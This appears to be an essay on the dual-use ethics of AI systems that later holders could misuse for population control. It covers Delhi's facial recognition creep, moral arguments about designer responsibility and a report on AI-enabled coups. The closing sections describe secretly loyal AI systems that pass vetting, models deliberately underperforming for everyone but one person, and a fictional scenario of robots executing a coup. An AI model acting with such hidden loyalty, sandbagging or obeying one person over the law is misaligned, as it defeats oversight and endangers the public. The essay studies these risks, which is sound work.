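# Dual-Use Ethics for AI: Designing for Misuse by Future Rulers and Adversaries

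## What dual use means for an AI system whose owner can change

A technology is dual-use when the same capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear fission can generate electricity or destroy a city, and a pattern-recognition algorithm can pick out cancer cells in a tissue sample or, after some adaptation, targets for a weapon. Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems are dual-use to some degree, and most can also pass from one controller to another when governments lose elections, companies change owners or chief executives, or spies steal software. The dual-use ethics of AI concerns whether someone who builds a system for a good purpose should design it with its later controllers in mind, including those who might turn it against the people it serves.

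Here, "holder" means whoever controls a system at a given time, whether the builder, a buyer, a successor government or a thief. The harmful use at the centre of the debate is population control, which means using monitoring, profiling, censorship, propaganda or force to keep a population from opposing those in power.

### Two meanings of one term

*Conceptualizing dual use* (2024), by the philosopher Hähnel, traces the term "dual use" to export control, where it referred to goods that firms made mainly for civilian customers but that a buyer could put to military use. The European Union's 2021 export regulation still defines dual-use items as those "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", including software and anything that helps to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Ethicists use the term more broadly, for anything that people could use for good or bad purposes.

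The two meanings of dual use lead to different conclusions in the cases that matter most for population control. When a police force switches a face-matching system from finding lost children to identifying demonstrators, the change is a major one in the wider sense but doesn't count in the civil-military sense, because both uses are civil.

But the wider sense of dual use covers nearly everything. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) gives the example of the kitchen knife, which is involved in at least half of knife crimes, though it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. One remedy the paper discusses is to reserve the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, whether through malice or negligence. That definition excludes kitchen knives but includes a system that can search a whole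 city's camera footage for a given face.

This wider sense took shape in the sciences. The Manhattan Project, which led to both the atomic bomb and nuclear power, raised hard questions for physicists about how open science should be. In the 1970s biologists observed a brief moratorium on some genetic engineering, and after the anthrax attacks of 2001 the debate turned to bioterrorism. The Fink Report, written for the US National Research Council in 2004, defined "dual use research of concern" as research that could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that others could divert directly, or that could threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Grinbaum and Adomaitis regard this as the most commonly accepted definition. Research of this kind soon followed. In 2005 one group reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, and in 2012 others published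 experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu airborne among mammals. The bird flu work led to a few months of restrictions on publication and a freeze on US federal funding that lasted until 2017.

The official US wording has changed since then in a way that matters for software. The 2012 policy, as quoted in ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* (ASPR is the preparedness office of the US health department), covered results that someone could "directly" misapply. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) widened this to results that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy's effective date, an executive order started the process of replacing it. Its successor, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk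 Life Sciences Research* (2026), ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, and for life-science research that involves foreign entities of concern. Its definitions do not include dual use. The prohibition does not cover purely computational research unless an entity of concern takes part, but the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

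Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted the older framework to large language models, the kind of AI that produces text, by rewriting the seven categories of worrying experiment that American biosecurity advisers had drawn up. For example, they replaced research that defeats an immunization with the development of language models too fast for watermarks, fact-checking and other countermeasures to keep up. The adaptation is useful but limited, because reviewers of dual-use research assess a project only while the research lasts, when they ask what somebody might do with the results. They don't hold another review when control of a system changes, such as when a police department gets a new commissioner.

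### What is different about software

Software spreads more easily than enriched uranium, which is scarce, or a pathogen, which needs a laboratory, because it can be copied at almost no cost and the copy works as well as the original. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point to Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 language model whose makers described it as "surprisingly small and easy/cheap to reproduce", and they liken the trend to the registry of standard biological parts that had opened synthetic biology to do-it-yourself builders. Some developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. An adversary (an outsider who obtains or attacks a system) then does not need to steal the model. But a copy of the software is not always enough, since the largest models need expensive hardware and a city's surveillance system also needs cameras.

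A general model also lacks the single purpose by which people usually tell use from misuse, so its designer cannot name one purpose and call everything else abuse. Hähnel borrows the example of a coffee machine, which someone could use to do bad things, but everyone knows what it is for. By contrast, Grinbaum and Adomaitis class language models as a "generalist technology" whose outputs span many contexts, and they list malevolent uses including fraud, disinformation, illegitimate surveillance and censorship.

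Very little may also have to change before an AI system can be misused. The 2024 policy refers to minor modification in the context of pathogens and toxins. For AI, the modification may be a paragraph of new instructions to a language model or a different file of photographs for a matching system.

### Three routes to a harmful holder

Suppose a city builds a face-matching system to find missing children. Parents supply photographs, and children's homes and railway station cameras supply the faces to compare them with. The software converts each face into a digital template, compares it with every template in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. An officer then reviews the likeliest matches and picks one or none. Tripathi and Jain, in *Explained*, distinguish this one-to-many search from the one-to-one check that unlocks a phone. Nothing in the search procedure is specific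 to children, so the same system can look for anyone whose photograph it is given.

An adversary, such as a foreign intelligence service, could break into the city's server and steal the program and the photographs. It could then run the program on its own footage, such as video of exiles outside an embassy, to find people on its own list, and use the photographs to trace particular families. It would not get the cameras, the live feeds or the officers. The city could not get the stolen copy back, even after noticing the breach and closing it.

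Lawful succession transfers far more than theft does. After an election, a sale or the appointment of a new chief executive, the next holder receives the cameras, feeds, staff, passwords and legal authority in working order. A new mayor who wants to know who attends opposition meetings need only load photographs of party members and send the alerts to a different desk. Encryption and access controls, the usual protections against theft, do not help here because the successor is entitled to the keys. What the designers left out, such as photographs the city never kept, might still limit the mayor, as might a law that the mayor cannot change alone.

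The same holder can also change its aim. The police chief adds wanted murderers to the list, which few people would oppose. Then the chief adds suspects from a riot, and later people who turn up at many demonstrations. Because there is no handover, there is no obvious moment for anyone to stop and check. The chief has everything a successor would have, as well as the goodwill earned by the search for children.

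Much of the writing on dual use considers only the thief. Hähnel argues that a good can become dual use if and only if it lends itself to both good and bad, and a user "who is not designated for the end use" intends to misuse it. Taken literally, the second condition leaves out two of the routes, because the new mayor and the police chief are both designated users. Hähnel's broader position has room for them, since it holds that dual use depends on the social relations around an item as well as on its properties and its users' intentions. Governments also write their dual-use rules mostly about others. In the American biology policy of 2026, for example, the entities of concern are foreign countries, and institutions and individuals outside the United States.

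The routes can combine, and a model's holder may have less control over it than they believe. For instance, someone may have trained a secret loyalty into the model, which is a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests while appearing to work normally.

### Delhi, and the idea of function creep

The face-matching example has a close counterpart in Delhi. In January 2018 the city's High Court directed the police to use facial recognition to find missing children, which the Carnegie Endowment (2020), a think tank, describes as a very specific use. In an early pilot, the police ran the software on around 45,000 children and recognised 2,930 of them as missing, according to Cuthbertson's *Indian Police Use New Facial Recognition Tool to Locate Thousands of Missing*. That result is hard to reconcile with the 2 per cent accuracy that the same police reported in court that year, though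 the two figures may well measure different things.

The police then widened their use of the software. The Star's *Police use face recognition software as India protests intensify* (2019) reports that in December 2019 they ran it at a political rally for the first time and began to feed it footage of protests against a new citizenship law to pick out "habitual protesters". The report relies on an Indian newspaper whose sources were anonymous, so it is weak evidence on its own. Better evidence comes from the force's February 2020 reply to a request for information, which the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns against such systems, describes in Project Panoptic's *Delhi Police*. The police cited the ruling on missing children as their legal basis for acquiring the technology and stated that they used it to match faces for investigations. Tripathi and Jain, who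 work for the same group, list uses after riots in 2020 and 2022 and after violence at the Red Fort in 2021.

In the summer of 2026, the police used the system at a protest at Jantar Mantar, in central Delhi. They told the Supreme Court that between July 20 and July 26 it had identified 2,873 people there with criminal records, Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They denied any indiscriminate surveillance and said that the system does not profile peaceful protesters who have no record. How much that assurance is worth depends on who is on the list. In The Tribune's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system, AI surveillance vehicles at Jantar Mantar*, an officer spoke of "known offenders". But the police described people accused of serious offences to the court, a wider group than those convicted, and the state decides whom to accuse.

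The same police force still uses the same program for its good purpose as well. An officer told The Hindu that the force frequently uses it to trace missing children and to identify bodies.

The Internet Freedom Foundation regards Delhi as a clear instance of function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one for which its holder introduced it. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Systems acquire new uses all the time, and people usually welcome this as innovation. Koops calls it creep when the change alters the kind of thing the system does but passes for more of the same, so people never have the argument they ought to have about it.

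This fits Delhi in 2020 well, when police used a ruling about lost children to justify facial recognition in criminal investigations. It fits less well in 2026, because the police now defend the practice openly before India's highest court. India lacks a dedicated law on facial recognition, as The News Minute's *Explained* points out.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social consequences of AI, disputes definitions like Koops's. It argues that function creep is "the modus operandi of algorithmic systems", that the ability to add functions is one of their core features, and that people should expect the rights violations that may follow. The designer of a face matcher for lost children can plead surprise when the demonstrators appear on the list if function creep is an exception, but that plea is much weaker if creep is normal.

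### What remains to settle

Foresight alone does not create a duty, so the first question is whether a designer has any moral responsibility for what a later owner does with the system. The arguments on this are mostly philosophical, but historical cases in which ordinary administrative records passed to hostile rulers give some idea of how foreseeable such a transfer is.

It also matters whether people who gained power through AI would give it up. If they reliably would, a bad holder would be a temporary problem and designers could worry less about the long run. The evidence is indirect. Theorists and surveyed experts have views on the question, including on AI workforces that openly obey one person instead of the law (singular loyalty). Field reports and statistical studies instead cover how governments already use AI on their populations and with what effect.

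The final question is whether the proposed design practices work. These include data minimisation (collecting and keeping only the data that a stated purpose needs), models that refuse certain orders, restricted release, and contracts that bind the buyer. This question can be studied directly through systems whose designers tried to limit their own operators, past decisions to release or withhold a model, experiments that test whether models refuse to assist repression, and a 2026 dispute over limits on US military use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

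## The moral argument over designing for later misuse

The Delhi police decided to search protest crowds with a program for finding lost children. The people who wrote the program did not, and anyone who objects to the searches will put most of the blame on the police. The claim that dual-use development requires dual-use ethics gives the programmers a duty of their own, an earlier and smaller one, to think about such uses while they can still do something about them. As an argument, it runs like this:

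1. Someone who builds a dual-use AI system can foresee that a later holder may misuse it.
2. Choices in the design can make that misuse less likely or less harmful.
3. Those choices cost little enough in comparison with the harm they would prevent.
4. So the designer has a duty to make them.

The argument that designers have a duty to guard against later misuse rests on premises about what they can foresee, what they can change and how much of a burden this would be. It also needs a moral principle, roughly that people who supply the means for a serious harm should reduce it when they can foresee it and the burden is reasonable. The philosophical disagreement is mostly about that principle, because another adult's free choice brings about the harm. The practical disagreement is about the premises, which may hold for only some systems. For instance, designers have no duty to reduce a harm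 that no design choice would affect.

*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) makes nearly the same argument. It reports on a survey of the field, the branch of AI that produces text, and argues that dual-use issues are real and some may be avoidable, so "we have a responsibility to learn about ways to achieve this". That is a duty to keep up with good practice, which is much easier to accept than a duty to change a product.

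### Two versions from AI research

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) put an early version of this argument to the whole field. It advises AI researchers and engineers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, to let worries about misuse influence what they study, and to contact "relevant actors when harmful applications are foreseeable". Its examples include giving policymakers technical advice and thinking about the possible applications of different projects before choosing one. The report covers political control as well as crime. It says that surveillance tools can catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens, and that content filters can bury fake news or manipulate opinion.

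But they don't argue for the step from the fact that AI is dual-use to the belief that researchers should take responsibility for it. Their advice also suits some threats better than others. Researchers who worry about criminals can sensibly alert the government, but it isn't obvious whom they should alert if they worry about a future government.

*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) considers developers whose civilian AI ends up being used in conflicts, but not firms that set out to build for security customers. Its argument uses the principle that people are morally responsible for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, whatever they intended. If a machine is set to kill a stranger when a certain person takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, and that person knows nothing about the machine, the death is not their fault. But someone who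 throws a rock at another person's head is still to blame even if they refuse to think about where the rock will land.

Trusilo and Danks think that the use of civilian AI in conflict is much more like the rock. Ukraine has used commercial face recognition from Clearview to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators. The defence contractor Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant built on a tuned version of an openly available language model from EleutherAI, although there is no evidence that the model's makers meant it for war. Developers can foresee that people will use civilian systems to fight, to support fighting (by sifting phone data, for example), and to carry out hostile acts short of war, such as spreading disinformation before an election. They can also foresee that people will blur the legal line between civilian and military targets by using these systems.

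They also raise the obvious objection that nobody holds hammer manufacturers responsible for what people do with hammers. They reply that AI has an exceptionally wide range of uses and that everyone in the field knows it. This reply is incomplete, since hammer makers also know that a hammer can break a skull. A better answer is that nobody can make a hammer that drives nails but can't break skulls, and that one hammer can do only limited damage. So a designer's responsibility depends mostly on whether a different design would reduce the harm and what would have to be given up to adopt it.

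Trusilo and Danks argue that the responsibility is prima facie, meaning that it stands unless something cancels it, and that developers can cancel some or all of it by taking three measures. Developers should have novices and experts, such as students and experienced commanders, attempt the same conflict tasks with the system to find out how much it adds to each group's abilities. They should hide watermarks in the model's parameters and outputs so that investigators can trace a misused model to its source. They should also watch for conflict-related use and report it to a government-led clearinghouse. Trusilo and Danks consider all this technically feasible, though they did not build or test any of it, and they are less hopeful about the politics.

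They illustrate the measures with a hypothetical case in which activists notice someone using a generative model to discredit an election. The activists report it to a federal clearinghouse, and a company recognises its own watermark in the material and restricts access to the model or modifies it. This works because the culprit is outside the government and uses a model the company controls. If a ministry ran the campaign on its own servers, the clearinghouse would be part of the same government as the culprit, and the company could not restrict the ministry's access.

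Monitoring could even make things worse, because a hostile successor would want to inherit a log of who asked a model about protests. Trusilo and Danks reject privacy objections to monitoring on the ground that nearly all companies already make money from user data, but that doesn't address the danger of a hostile successor inheriting the data. Only the testing would be as useful against a lawful successor as against a thief, and it only shows the designer the risks without reducing them.

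### Harm through another person's free choice

It still isn't clear why a designer should be responsible for what a ruler freely decides to do. Philosophers debated the same question about dangerous biology. *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013) collects a range of answers, three of which apply well to software.

A lifeguard at a swimming pool has a special duty to watch the toddlers that a passer-by does not, and we blame the lifeguard for failing to notice one in trouble. John Forge argues that scientists have a similar role because their work affects people so deeply. He therefore holds them responsible for what they foresaw and what they should have foreseen, as well as what they intended, so having meant only the good use does not excuse them.

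He says that providing the means to harm is a different act from harming, and that condemning it takes further argument. He concludes that dual-use work needs a justification, and he makes the unusual suggestion that the researcher proceed as if the bad use were the project's main purpose, then cite the good use as a reason not to abandon it. He counts the good use only if it prevents harm.

A program that finds missing children would pass Forge's test, or at least have some justification under it. The same program used to sort holiday photographs would fail, because Forge gives convenience no weight. This seems too strict for general-purpose AI, where much of the benefit is saved time. Forge admits that his account is cautious and that researchers may not welcome it.

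Suzanne Uniacke approaches the question through the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. Under this doctrine, someone may cause a bad effect that it would be wrong to intend, provided that the act is good or indifferent in itself, the agent doesn't intend the bad effect, the bad effect isn't the means to the good one, and the good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad. For example, a driver whose brakes fail on a hill may swerve away from a group of children even though she foresees hitting a pedestrian, because she doesn't aim to hit him and would be glad to miss him.

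Uniacke argues that the doctrine of double effect does not clear designers merely because they mean well. The driver remains answerable for the pedestrian and must do what she can to spare him, such as sounding the horn. Uniacke also points out that dual use is not a standard case of double effect. The driver is nearly certain to harm the pedestrian directly by her own action, but research is misused only if somebody else decides to misuse it, which is uncertain.

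Uniacke compares two cases. In one, the Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. Refusing has a foreseeable bad result but doesn't give the torturers any means they lacked. In the other, a bartender takes due care but still supplies the means for harm, knowing that some customer will eventually drive home drunk and may kill someone. Uniacke concludes that people are accountable for another person's wrong if they could reasonably foresee it and they provided the means or the opportunity. They then also have a duty to try to prevent the wrong, which is stronger than everyone's general duty to prevent harm.

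Like a bartender serving drinks, a company that sells a face-matching system to a city bears some responsibility for what happens afterwards, though it need not stop selling. A company that hears about another firm's customer misusing a similar product has only the same general duty as anyone else.

Expected-value reasoning, as Thomas Douglas's chapter describes it, treats another person's free choice as a probability. His example is a scientist who could find out how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The work has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance of enabling a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. The expected gain is 2,500 lives and the expected loss is 5,000, so the project has an expected net loss of 2,500 lives and, by this reasoning, she should not pursue it. A 5 per cent chance of a laboratory accident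 that killed as many people would count the same as the attack.

Many people find that hard to accept, and Douglas lists three reasons they might give for discounting the attack. The scientist would allow it without causing it, she would foresee it without intending it, and she would at most be an accomplice to someone else's wrong. He doesn't say whether these reasons are good, but he suggests that anyone who accepts them could include them in the sum as weights, which would at least force them to say how large the discount is. For example, a designer might count a future mayor's crimes half as much as the designer's own.

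Douglas also distinguishes the standard for judging whether a decision is right from the method for reaching it. Calculating expected values for every project would take time and skill that most researchers lack, and people bring their biases to the estimates. So it may be best for most designers to follow simple rules and for a committee of experts to calculate expected values in hard cases.

All three accounts leave the designer with some responsibility for what others do. Forge and Uniacke hold the designer responsible for what the designer supplies, while Douglas, in the basic version of the account, holds the designer responsible for the difference that supplying it makes.

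### A worked example

Some invented figures show when that disagreement matters. They are an illustration only and describe no real system.

A hypothetical city's face-matching system brings benefits worth 100 units a year. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that someone hostile will control the system and do damage worth 1,000 units, so the expected damage is 20 units a year. The designers could add a restriction, such as deleting every unmatched face immediately. This would reduce the benefits by 5 units a year but halve the expected damage, saving 10 units, so the restriction is worth having.

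Now suppose the hostile holder could get an equally good tool elsewhere 60 per cent of the time. The restriction then makes a difference only in the other 40 per cent of cases. It prevents a loss of 4 while still causing a loss of 5, so it is no longer worth having. The two losses are equal when the chance of finding a substitute is 50 per cent.

| Assumptions | Expected damage prevented per year | After subtracting the cost of 5 |
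|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a hostile holder, no substitute | 10 | +5 |
| 2% chance, equal tool elsewhere 60% of the time | 4 | −1 |
| 0.5% chance, no substitute | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2% chance, equal tool elsewhere 60% of the time, holder stays five years | 20 | +15 |

In the last row, a hostile holder has a 2 per cent chance of taking over in any given year, and then does damage worth 1,000 a year for five years. The restriction is again worthwhile by a wide margin, even though a substitute is just as easy to find. The length of time a bad holder stays in control therefore matters as much as how often one takes over.

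On these figures, the system is worth 80 a year on balance even without the restriction, and the city would be better off without the system only if the chance of a hostile holder rose above 10 per cent a year. This is why the argument is more about restrictions than about whether to build at all.

Real designers would have little evidence for the 2 per cent and perhaps less for the 60 per cent. In such cases, Douglas advises treating the result as an imperfect guide and being ready to depart from it to account for things the calculation omits. Risk itself may be one of these. Some philosophers hold that people should accept a somewhat worse average result to avoid a small chance of disaster, which would favour the restriction in a close case like the one in the second row.

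### If someone else would supply it

Replaceability is the degree to which a harmful user could get the same capability elsewhere. On the expected-value account, it greatly weakens the case for restriction. Douglas's flu example leaves it out because he assumes that nobody else would make the discovery. In real cases, he notes, someone else might, so both of the scientist's options usually carry risk.

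The objection does much less damage on Uniacke's account. She holds the bartender accountable even if the customer could have got drunk without him, say at another bar across the road. Some readers will see this as a concern for keeping one's own hands clean, since the pedestrian dies whichever bar serves the drink. But there are also replies that work on the expected-value account.

An equal tool may be hard to find. A new mayor can buy matching software from another vendor within weeks but can't buy ten years of recorded faces that the city never kept, so a restriction on records is much harder to get around than one on software. Restrictions are also more likely to stop a small police force than a foreign intelligence service. Brundage and colleagues thought that limiting the spread of AI code was unlikely to fully prevent malicious use, because a determined and well-funded actor can steal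 it, but that a combination of other precautions could reduce the risk from less capable actors.

The chance of finding a substitute also depends partly on what designers do. If ten vendors each decide against the restriction because the other nine would supply an unrestricted product, the hostile holder will find one. If all ten adopted it, each would be back in the first row of the table. This is a stronger reason for vendors to agree on common limits, or for a law to impose them, than for any one vendor to act alone.

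Finally, the person who estimates replaceability is often the one who would profit from the sale, and so has a reason to believe that the buyer would otherwise have bought elsewhere. That claim deserves the same scrutiny as any other sales forecast. Douglas mentions self-serving bias among the ways such estimates go wrong, and thinks that writing the numbers down may help expose it.

Restricted models also tend to become easier to replace over time. Trusilo and Danks guessed in 2024 that the models then used in military-grade systems would be available to almost anyone within two or three years. If they are right, restricting a model does little more than delay misuse. That delay may be enough if others use it to pass a law or build a defence.

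### If nobody can predict the later use

Forge thinks that some misuse is clear in advance, although a designer might object that it is obvious only afterwards. He partly concedes the objection, since Newton could hardly have foreseen every application of gravitation. But he argues that if physicists had published everything they knew about the uranium nucleus in 1939 and 1940, there would have been a significant chance of Germany trying harder to build a bomb.

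The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a fuller answer in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to find the moral problems of a technology early enough to change it. Lazar admits that its record is poor. Writers predicted that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers, that synthetic text would by itself destroy democratic institutions, and that targeted advertising would turn everyone into puppets. What happened was much more complicated. He blames the errors on technological determinism, by which he means predicting a technology's overall effects from its internal properties while ignoring the society around it.

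His remedy is for ethicists to predict less and instead ask what hazards and opportunities would arise if a plausible extension of today's systems arrived in today's institutions. "Technological horizon" is his term for the range of futures that people can reasonably understand this way. Ethicists look within it for affordances, which are properties of a system that make some outcomes more or less likely without making them inevitable.

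The designer of the city's face matcher could foresee its misuse without predicting which mayor will win or what the mayor will want. A one-to-many search finds whoever is on the list, and a new mayor or someone in the police may one day change the list. Foreseeing misuse is much harder for a general language model, which has so many possible misuses that listing them gives little guidance on what to restrict.

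Lazar thinks looking ahead is most useful when progress is fast, discoveries reach the public quickly, the best and worst outcomes are far apart, and people can influence which one comes about. He considers the speed of AI adoption debatable but thinks AI meets the other conditions. On influence, he rightly points out that ethicists who studied human cloning could advise on whether to let the scientists proceed but could not adjust the cloning process, whereas the design of an AI system offers many points at which someone can change what it does.

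As evidence that this works, Lazar cites discrimination by machine-learning systems. Researchers warned early that carelessly built systems would treat disadvantaged minorities unfairly, and the harm so far has been smaller than their work might have led readers to fear. He credits the warnings. He may be right, but he has no measure of what would have happened without them, and slow adoption could also explain part of the result. Any successful precaution has this problem, because no one can observe the harm it prevented.

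### If caution costs too much

Precautions can also deprive people of tools they need. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which compares AI with computer security, reports that security researchers have overwhelmingly favoured developing dual-use security and privacy tools. One reason is that the functions open to abuse also protect dissidents, journalists and victims. The other is that people have to study such tools to understand the harms and how to limit them.

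This matters especially for population control, because the people the tool benefits are the ones a hostile ruler would target. A rule against building anything that criminals might misuse would help that ruler. According to the paper, the judgment also depends on context. A tool that lets one person hide a message mostly shifts power towards individuals, whereas a tool that searches a city's cameras mostly shifts it towards whoever runs the cameras.

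The argument for dual-use ethics already accounts for lost benefits, since it holds only where the loss is proportionate. In the worked example, the restriction would be unjustified if the lost benefits exceeded 10 a year. The objection is therefore a reason to weigh benefits against harms honestly, and it applies most strongly to designers who withhold a system altogether. Brundage and colleagues also warn that companies should not use fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real concern is competition.

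### If many hands are involved

In *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026), the bioethicist Williams-Jones objects that people debating AI ethics keep asking what the researchers intended, which focuses attention on one group at one moment. In practice, he writes, researchers shape what is foreseeable, funders and institutions decide what gets support, governments regulate particular uses (often late), and no one oversees the whole. He would rather ask who is in a position to notice a risk and whether they have the means to act on it. He also complains that people misuse the label "dual use", sometimes to accuse researchers of recklessness, which makes them keep quiet, and sometimes to justify sweeping restrictions without much analysis.

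The complaint about intent does not defeat the argument in premises, because none of the premises concerns intent. Some recent proposals for AI also set intent aside. The framework in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) bases safeguards on what research could enable, regardless of what the researchers intend. Under such a rule, the makers of a game character that deceives players to train their judgment would face the same precautions as anyone else who built that capability.

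*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of distributed moral responsibility. Many small actions, none of them good or evil in itself, can together produce a wrong, and Floridi by default holds everyone who contributed fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. Good reasons can override this default. One such reason, according to the paper, is that toolmakers may lack the foresight or power that blame normally requires. Blaming them for something they could not have known, despite taking proper care, would mean holding them accountable retroactively.

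If everyone is fully responsible, each person is tempted to wait for somebody else to act. Williams-Jones's question is more useful because answering it means sorting people by what they can do. The designer of the face matcher can readily limit what it stores but can't easily watch how the city uses it ten years later. A judge or an auditor is in the opposite position. The designer's duty is therefore limited, but other people's duties do not replace it. It becomes more important when the state controls the later safeguards and is also the likely source of misuse.

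### Who should hold the power

The arguments so far assume that a system is neutral until somebody misuses it. In a 1980 essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies are not neutral, because their design favours particular political arrangements and in some cases practically requires them. An atom bomb, for example, needs a centralised chain of command.

Two face matchers could differ in the same way. One sends every face to a central store, while the other compares faces inside each camera and passes on only the matches. Both can find a lost child, but only the first gives whoever runs it a record of everyone's movements. On Winner's argument, the designer's task therefore includes asking which kind of holder the design suits, as well as guarding against a bad one. The central store won't necessarily lead to tyranny. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment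 Institute, Lazar cites Winner for the view that a technology's effects also depend on the society around it. His example is software agents that carry out tasks for people. He expects them to concentrate power further if they arrive in an economy that a few large platforms dominate, but says this is one tendency among others.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, adds that power over people needs more than a good purpose. Those who exercise it must use it for justified ends, follow proper procedures (making consistent decisions that people can understand the reasons for and contest), and have the authority to use it at all. Even a kind and competent ruler whom nobody appointed leaves people less free, less equal and less able to govern themselves. Good results might outweigh that objection without removing it.

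The worked example counts damage only when the holder is hostile, so it assigns no damage to a benevolent holder with total knowledge of the city. Lazar thinks something is already wrong in that case. The good intentions also may not last. He points to Twitter, where the change of leadership in 2022 showed how easily the intentions behind a platform can change with its owner.

But the question of authority also applies to designers who do what dual-use ethics recommends. During the Covid-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps needed a Bluetooth protocol from Apple and Google to work properly on most phones. The two companies chose a decentralised version, which created no central database of contacts for a later ruler to inherit but also prevented the apps from supporting manual contact tracing. A designer worried about future misuse might well have made the same choice. Lazar objects that the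 public health authorities of democracies should have made it, and leaves aside whether the companies struck the right balance. The objection is stronger when a company tries to restrain an elected government, as in the 2026 dispute over Claude.

Designers can partly answer Lazar's objection by choosing limits that bind everyone, including themselves. If a system never collects certain data, the company can't use the data either, and nobody has to ask its permission. A limit that the company waives or enforces case by case gives it continuing power over its customers and the people they govern. But a limit that binds everyone is also a choice somebody made on the public's behalf, and Lazar would still ask who authorised it.

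## Theory and expert opinion on whether AI-based power would be given up

If a hostile ruler would never give up AI-based power, designers have reason to guard against even a small chance of one taking over. Nobody has yet held the kind of AI-based power that theorists worry about, so the evidence on whether people would give it up is mostly arguments about how AI would change a ruler's position, along with some history and surveys of experts.

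### Why rulers have needed other people

A president who wants to close parliament by force needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out. Afterwards, the president needs officials to run the ministries and workers to produce wealth. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly, go on strike or tell a journalist. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from this dependence. They write that even dictators rely on others to stay in power, and that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on rulers throughout history.

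Soldiers also watch one another. Joining a coup that fails is dangerous, so a soldier who expects the others to stay in barracks will probably stay there too. This helps explain why even attempted military coups are rare in mature democracies. It also explains why plotters try to make their success look inevitable.

Soldiers' power to refuse orders does not always protect good governments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts the Chilean coup of September 11, 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier his coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44 per cent, from 36 per cent in 1970, but he could do little to stop the military from defecting. An automated army that obeyed the constitution might have saved him, so the danger of such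 an army depends on whom it obeys.

### Three ways AI could remove that dependence

Forethought describes three changes that would let a small group, or even one person, take power without much human help.

Singular loyalty is open obedience to one person or a small group. Human staff can withdraw their loyalty, whereas a developer could train an AI system to obey a named person and then make as many copies as the ruler wants. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because people will press for government and military systems to follow the law. But a head of state is often also the commander-in-chief, which is a respectable reason for asking that robot soldiers obey their orders. In one scenario in Forethought's report, officials buy such robots while tensions with a rival power are rising. They train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling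 which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, including ones that could help a coup.

That scenario does not require anyone to be planning a coup when the army buys the robots. The officials also face a design problem, because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis authorities may disagree about what is legal. A robot that refuses orders too readily would make a poor soldier, and people may be reluctant to let it judge its commander.

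Another is secret loyalty, and Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to plant one. The executive could tell the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors until the army bought one. Careful vetting at purchase might come too late, because the earlier systems could already have helped the new ones pass. In April 2025, Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be hard to slip into a prominent model. It expected both hiding and detection to improve. Researchers have begun to test how well detection works.

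The last change is exclusive access, in which only a few people can use AI that surpasses human experts at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. They might use it to take over an army's robots, or to design and build a private force in secret. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to fall as costs rise, and perhaps as governments merge projects for security. Within each project, many researchers need the strongest models for their work today, but executives could keep those models to themselves once AI does the research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly argues that although traditional coups need many conspirators, an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of their company's next model could start to gather power without oversight.

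These changes reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI staff openly obey every order can have them plant secret loyalties, with no human employee to object. Exclusive access to the best models makes those loyalties harder to find, since outside auditors have weaker tools. It also gives a head of state expert advice on getting loyal systems into the army. Secretly loyal systems can preserve that exclusive access by deliberately working badly for everyone except the person they serve.

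Forethought illustrates the combination with a fictional character, Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons, so he has those systems build a secret loyalty to him into everything they design. The army adopts their designs. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders the army's robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The story shows how a defensible worry about misuse by others could lead someone to seize power, but it isn't evidence of how likely such a coup is.

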